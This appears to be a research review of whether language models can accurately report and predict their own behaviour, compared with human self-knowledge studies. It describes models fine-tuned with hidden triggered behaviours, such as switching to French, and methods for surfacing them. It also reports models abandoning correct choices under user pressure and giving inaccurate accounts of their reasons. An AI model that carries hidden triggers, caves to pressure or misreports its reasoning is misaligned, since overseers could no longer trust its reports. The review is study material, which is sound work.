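Asking the models what they would have decided without knowing a person's race or gender moved their answers further from what they did decide without that information. Log odds can exaggerate such differences, since going from 99% to 99.99% is a change of 4.6. But the instruction also made the models much more likely to say yes, especially when they would have said no without the information. Christian and Mazor got better results by showing a model the answer of a fresh copy that had never seen the person's race or gender, which works because the model no longer has to predict that answer.

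### Training models to describe themselves

Developers could train a model on a record of its own behaviour, but the training may change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how much more readily they endorsed a behaviour when doing so meant answering "yes" rather than "no". All four became better at predicting this tendency, but the tendency also shifted. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions then correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model partly describes how it behaved before training. However, their figures don't show this for every model. Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour shifted most, but its predictions are listed as fitting the new behaviour better (0.93) than the old (0.74).

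A model trained on examples of its earlier behaviour can learn to report its current behaviour, if that behaviour hasn't changed too much. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used such examples to train Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a hint or other cue. They also trained it to keep behaving much as before. Its behaviour still changed somewhat, and when the old and new behaviour called for different reports, the model usually described the new behaviour. It did so in 79% of these cases for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the training that limited changes in behaviour, its reports fitted the old behaviour better. This may help explain why training a model on its own earlier behaviour sometimes produces outdated reports.

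Other training aims to make a model reveal behaviour its users don't know about. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B to have hidden behaviours, such as replying in French after a rare trigger. They then gave each model an adapter, a small set of extra weights. While the model answered general questions about itself, the adapter pushed the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with the data it was fine-tuned on.

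The researchers asked each model 100 questions, took five answers to each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five described the right behaviour. The average success rate over seven hidden behaviours and one control was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier method that used one adapter for all models. The share of answers that described a behaviour the model didn't have fell from 59% to 29%. An auditor still wouldn't know which of the five answers to believe.

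These reports became common only after the model had learned the behaviour. Early in training, when the trigger had little effect, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report that the model switched to French. Once the trigger usually worked, more than half did, so the reports were not just a summary of the training data. But the model needed an adapter built from its own activity, so this is better evidence that researchers can extract the information than that models will report it unaided.

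### Whether the report and the behaviour share a cause

Even an accurate forecast may lack what Lindsey calls grounding, because it might have been the same if the behaviour had been different. Researchers can look inside the network to see whether the forecast and the behaviour share a cause. When Guo and colleagues swapped parts of the internal activity between prompts, the effects on the trained model's answers and on its reports were closely correlated (0.89). The correlation was only 0.53 in the version whose reports fitted its old behaviour better.

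Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, developed a test of this kind that doesn't require anyone to read the reports. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. One character might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The researchers never told the model these preferences or trained it to report them, but later asked it how heavily it had weighed each attribute and compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices.

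| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended preferences | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could say what its choices depended on. The researchers then trained a small adapter on the model at each of these two stages, using the same new character for both. They kept 32 pairs in which both versions chose well but only the later one reported accurately. For each part of an adapter, they estimated how much it contributed to the choices and how much to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones.

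Accurate and inaccurate reporters also differed in which layers contributed most to their choices. In accurate reporters, contributions to both choices and reports peaked at layer 38 of 64. In inaccurate reporters, contributions to reports peaked at the same layer, but contributions to choices peaked 11 layers later. The researchers suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough in the network for the parts that put it into words to use it. Training only the first 10 to 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers made its reports much more accurate, which supports this explanation.

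Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the shared parts had a real effect by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

Operators can't yet use the test to decide whether to trust a particular model. The two groups' scores overlapped, and a low score doesn't show that a report is wrong. All the accurate reporters came from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so some of the difference could be due to the extra training itself. The preferences were simple and belonged to fictional characters, whereas a model forecasting whether it will give in to an insistent guest is predicting its own behaviour in a future conversation.

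## Where comparisons with human reasoning hold and where they fail

People also misreport their reasons, misjudge evidence and fail to do what they said they would. A model that makes these mistakes may be no worse than a person doing the same job. But its mistakes may have different causes, in which case psychologists' findings about human self-reports are a poor guide to the model's self-reports.

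### How well people know their own reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a survey in which 52 passers-by compared the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the rightmost pair as the best almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples from categories such as detergents. Learning "ocean-moon" made students more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked whether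 the pairs had played a part, about a third of the students agreed. But for one target word, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number the cue had probably influenced.

People may explain their behaviour with the same general theories that an outsider would use. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Latané and Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses were present. The participants insisted that the others had made no difference, and people who only heard a description of the experiments also predicted no difference. Blandfort and Pawar's models similarly predicted their own behaviour no better than they could by describing AI agents in general.

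These studies do not show how often everyday explanations are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where people would be mistaken. Philosophers also dispute what the stocking survey implies. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it fail to identify what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper could know that the last pair seemed finest without knowing that its position was the reason.

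### How people weigh evidence

People's updates also depart from Bayes' theorem. In an experiment by the psychologist Ward Edwards, one bag held 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another held the reverse. If someone picks a bag at random, draws 12 chips with replacement, and gets 8 red and 4 blue, the odds that it is the mostly red bag are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the probability is 97%. People typically answered between 70% and 80%. Psychologists call this conservative updating.

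In other situations people overreact. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2012, a reprint of work from 1992) offers one explanation for both errors. According to the summary in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001), people pay too much attention to how extreme the evidence is (its strength) and too little to how statistically reliable it is (its weight).

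Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. The Bayes factor for the first possibility is

1.5^(heads − tails)

Four heads in four tosses and 22 heads in 40 tosses both give 1.5⁴, or about 5. From even odds, each should therefore lead to a credence of about 84%. The short run looks more striking, so people tend to be too confident after it and not confident enough after the long one. (Weight in this sense is not the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is the same for both samples.)

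Models that answered without reasoning erred in both directions in the coin experiments, so a correction designed for human conservatism may not work for them.

### How often people do what they intend

Intentions predict human behaviour only moderately well. Prestwich et al. (2015) cite a review of 422 studies with 82,107 participants, in which intentions accounted for an average of 28% of the variance in behaviour, equivalent to the correlation of 0.53 that McDermott (2016) reports. Some of this correlation may come from influences on both intentions and behaviour, such as habits. In 47 experiments that changed people's intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, behaviour changed by only 0.36.

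The 28% figure is not the share of plans that people carry out. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* combined studies of exercise and put the gap between intention and behaviour at 48%, which came from people who intended to exercise but didn't.

People also follow through less often when they commit further ahead. Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity*, analysed 1,862 study slots that learners had booked on an online course. Learners counted as turning up if they watched for more than a minute. They turned up for 88.8% of slots booked on the same day, 73.6% of those booked a day ahead and 62.5% of those booked two days ahead, although the last group had only 16 bookings. They studied for at least half of the slot in only 54.9% of all bookings.

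Models also often missed tasks that they were given on one simulated day and had to do on another. But Meenakshi V and colleagues explain the human case by the immediate burden of studying and its distant reward. A model that has lost track of a task needs a better record of it, and a quicker reward probably wouldn't help.

The share of variance explained is also a misleading way to compare people with models. Kang and colleagues' models nearly always kept their commitments to follow company policy, which is better than most people do with exercise. But the models would score zero on the measure that gives people 28%, because all their commitments were strong and so differences between them could explain none of the variation in behaviour.

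### Swapping a choice

The stocking survey shows that shoppers as a group were wrong about their reasons, but it can't identify which shoppers were wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual false explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

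Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they mentioned afterwards raised the figure to at most 26%. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the substituted face had. On average, explanations of swapped choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with a task that developers use to collect training data for chatbots. Fifty people picked the better AI reply in each of 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected reply on the next page as the participant's choice and asked them to justify it. Participants identified only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. But some trace of the original choice often remained, since 34.5% of the justifications described the reply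 the person had really chosen. Another 21% described the substitute, and most of the rest were too vague to match either.

Wu then tested fifteen models. Each model picked a reply and gave its reasons, and the next message either misstated that choice or pressured the model to change it.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| People see the rejected reply presented as their choice | They miss 91.0% of swaps |
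| A calm message says that the model chose the other reply | Nine models accept this at most 1.5% of the time, and six accept it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time |
| The user states the model's choice correctly but says the other reply is much better | Models typically give in 91.4% of the time (median of 13 models) |

The two figures near 91% measure different failures. People usually didn't notice the change, whereas the models under pressure had a correct statement of their choice in front of them but abandoned it. Many of these models had corrected a calm misstatement almost every time, so forgetting can't explain why they gave in. A user's opinion can be a reason to reconsider a close decision, but it is unlikely to justify a change in nine cases out of ten.

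The models could reread their first answer, whereas people had to rely on memory, so the models' better performance against misstatements doesn't show better self-knowledge. When Wu limited the first answer to a label, with no reasons, acceptance of misstatements rose significantly in four models, including from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1, but stayed near zero in six. Wu concludes that detection often depends on shallow text matching rather than self-monitoring. However, a model could find its earlier choice only in the written record, and a careful person would also check a record if they had one. The worrying result is that some models failed to use the label when it was still in their context.

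The tricks also differed, because the people saw substituted text and the models were given a false statement about a label. Kumaran and colleagues used a closer equivalent by altering Gemma 3 12B's own earlier answer, and the model usually rejected the planted answer.

### Whether similar behaviour has a similar cause

People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the view they defended, especially if they believe they chose to write it. A common explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own attitudes. People who were told to write the essay can attribute it to the instruction, so they have less need to reconcile it with what they believe.

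Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested GPT-4o for the same pattern. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution, and then rated Putin on four questions. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge. In the larger of two experiments (900 runs), they ordered a particular essay in half of the prompts. In the other half, they told GPT-4o that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful.

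The table shows how far the ratings moved from those given after a control essay, in standard deviations.

| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that praise in the context could simply make further praise more likely, but argue that this would not explain why offering a choice increased the shift. Essay quality, as rated by another model, did not explain it either. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that works like a human sense of self, but leave open whether the mechanism is the same.

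Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first experiment but sometimes had the user supply the essay. GPT-4o's ratings shifted whether the model or the user had written it. Dissonance can't explain a shift after reading someone else's essay, so Cummins and colleagues attribute the shifts to the model's general sensitivity to its context. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance. They also argue that new data undermine the criticism.

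The critics have the better explanation for most of the effect. About three-quarters of the shift occurred when GPT-4o had no choice, whereas people who write under orders usually change their attitudes little. The remaining quarter is harder to explain because Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between ordered and chosen essays. They point out that small differences in wording can greatly alter a model's output, and an offer of choice is a difference in wording. To test whether wording or consistency with its own conduct explains the remainder, researchers could offer GPT-4o the choice and then supply an essay someone else had written. If the choice still increased the shift, consistency could not be the reason.

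Models do sometimes treat text differently depending on who they are told wrote it. Gemma stuck to a visible first answer only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested eight models on dilemmas and found that none was more committed to a view attributed to the user than to one attributed to itself.

On either explanation, GPT-4o's ratings were not sensitive to reasons. Its own essay gave it no new evidence about Putin, and the prompt included an instruction to set the essay aside.

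### Inferences that don't carry over

A person who says on Monday and again on Thursday that rain is 70% likely has probably held some view in between. Human memory is fallible, as choice blindness shows, but it is usually reliable enough for us to treat both reports as describing one continuing view. A model works out its answer each time from its weights and the preceding text, so comparing its answers doesn't show whether it held a view between them or changed its mind. The weights persist across conversations, so a belief learned in training can appear in any of them. But a decision made during a conversation lasts only if something records it, and in the secret-choice experiments the models reported choices that nothing had recorded.

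One model can also hold thousands of conversations at once. A caterer who promises not to raise the price is bound by that promise when writing the bill, but a promise a model makes in one conversation isn't available in the others unless a memory system passes it on. An operator therefore can't infer from a plan stated in one conversation that other instances will follow it.

Agreement between instances of one model is also weaker evidence than agreement between people. If ten forecasters each had independent evidence that doubled the odds of rain, their combined evidence would multiply the odds by 1,024. Ten runs of a model that has read one weather report mostly repeat the same evidence. People's ratings vary partly because their opinions differ, whereas repeated runs of one model start from the same weights. Lehr and colleagues describe GPT-4o's shifts as enormous by human standards,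 but their measure of effect size divides the shift by the spread of the ratings, so a large effect can reflect a small spread.

Training makes it harder to infer a model's state from its description of that state. People learn from others how to talk about their minds, but a developer can reward a model directly for describing itself in a particular way. Models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, which is why *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* warns against taking their convincing personal narratives at face value. Ackerman, in *Introspection in LLMs*, adds that people rarely write that they can't access their internal states, so a model may have few examples of that admission. A model's statement that it feels unsure is therefore weak evidence that it is unsure, and a trained denial of inner states is weak evidence that it has none. Ackerman recommends testing models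 as researchers test animals, with tasks that require them to use information about their own states to choose an action.

Sampling also makes it unsafe to infer that a model had a reason for giving one answer rather than another. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% and "no" 45%, and the program picks "yes". The evidence in the context may explain why "yes" had a 55% chance, but only the random draw explains why the model answered "yes" this time. The question "Why did you say yes rather than no?" may therefore have no good answer. The shoppers overlooked an influence on their judgement, but here the deciding event happened outside the network. If the model answers "no" on a second run, it would also be a mistake to infer that one of the two answers was a lie. People's answers may be partly random too, but randomness is much easier to measure in a model because researchers can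 return it to exactly the same state and ask again.

### The argument from a missing subject

Some philosophers think differences like these rule out introspection altogether. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that introspection requires a subject that lasts through the process, because it takes time and gives a subject knowledge of its own states. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a person lasts through connections such as memories and persisting beliefs, provided that these have the right kind of cause. Zakharova follows Jonathan Birch in arguing that current models lack such connections, because each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, perhaps in a different data centre, and the link between steps is a written record that the model rereads.

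Zakharova compares the model's apparent personality to a fictional character who keeps a diary. The diary may be full of reflection, but that doesn't make the character a real person who reflects.

Requiring a subject to persist over time may ask too much of introspection, since a person with severe memory loss who relies on notes can still report feeling hungry. Zakharova anticipates the related objection that a subject might exist for only a moment, and offers a second argument that doesn't depend on persistence. Someone who feels hungry may have mistaken another feeling for hunger, but can't sensibly wonder whether the feeling belongs to someone else. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification.

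Zakharova argues that models lack this immunity because they judge themselves from information that could equally be about another system. In a study by Comsa and Shanahan, a model examined text it had just written to estimate its own sampling temperature, a setting that makes text more varied when it is high. Similarly, a person could guess from a muddled paragraph about elephants that its author had been anxious, whether the paragraph was their own or someone else's. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge temperature any better from their own text than from another model's.

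If models learn about themselves only from public text, they should do equally well on both. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own short replies better than other models trained on the same facts did, which counts against extending this claim to all self-reports. But no result about accuracy could refute Zakharova's first argument, that even a perfectly accurate report is not introspection unless a lasting subject makes it. Zakharova also argues that self-monitoring is not enough for introspection, since a network of thermostats can monitor itself and send readings to its owner's phone.

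A model's reports can respond to reasons even if no lasting subject makes them. A falling barometer can raise the model's stated chance of rain even if only text connects one step to the next. The lack of a lasting subject matters more for intentions, because "I will book the hall" is useful only if some later step makes the booking. If text is the only connection, removing the record of a plan should remove the plan, unless the weights or the remaining context would lead the model to make it again. Researchers can test this without deciding what a subject is.

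### The case that models could introspect better than people

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue that models may have genuine introspective abilities and could even surpass people. They reject five objections:

- training data contains no direct route to self-knowledge
- a model's knowledge is static but mental states change
- reinforcement learning distorts self-reports
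- models themselves deny having inner experience
- models only imitate language without understanding it.

Some argue that models' processing power and skill at recognising patterns may give them better theories of mind than people have. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* raises an objection, suggesting that there may be no way to derive the results of introspection from patterns in training text.

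If Cappelen and Dever are right, self-reports should become more accurate as models become more capable, and eventually more accurate than people's. A better theory of mind should also help a model understand other minds, so its predictions about both itself and other models could improve. An advantage only in predicting itself would need a further explanation, such as access to its own internal states.

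So far, little evidence supports the claim that models are already better than people. Blandfort and Pawar found no clear advantage for frontier models in predicting their own behaviour, and Binder and colleagues' models failed on more complex tasks and on tasks unlike those in their training. But these studies compared models with other models, so they don't establish that people would do better. To compare the two directly, researchers could give people the same drug choices that Freedman and Toni gave to models, and measure how well each group's stated reasons matched its choices. Both groups would need the same access to a record of their earlier answers, since otherwise any difference between them might come from that access.
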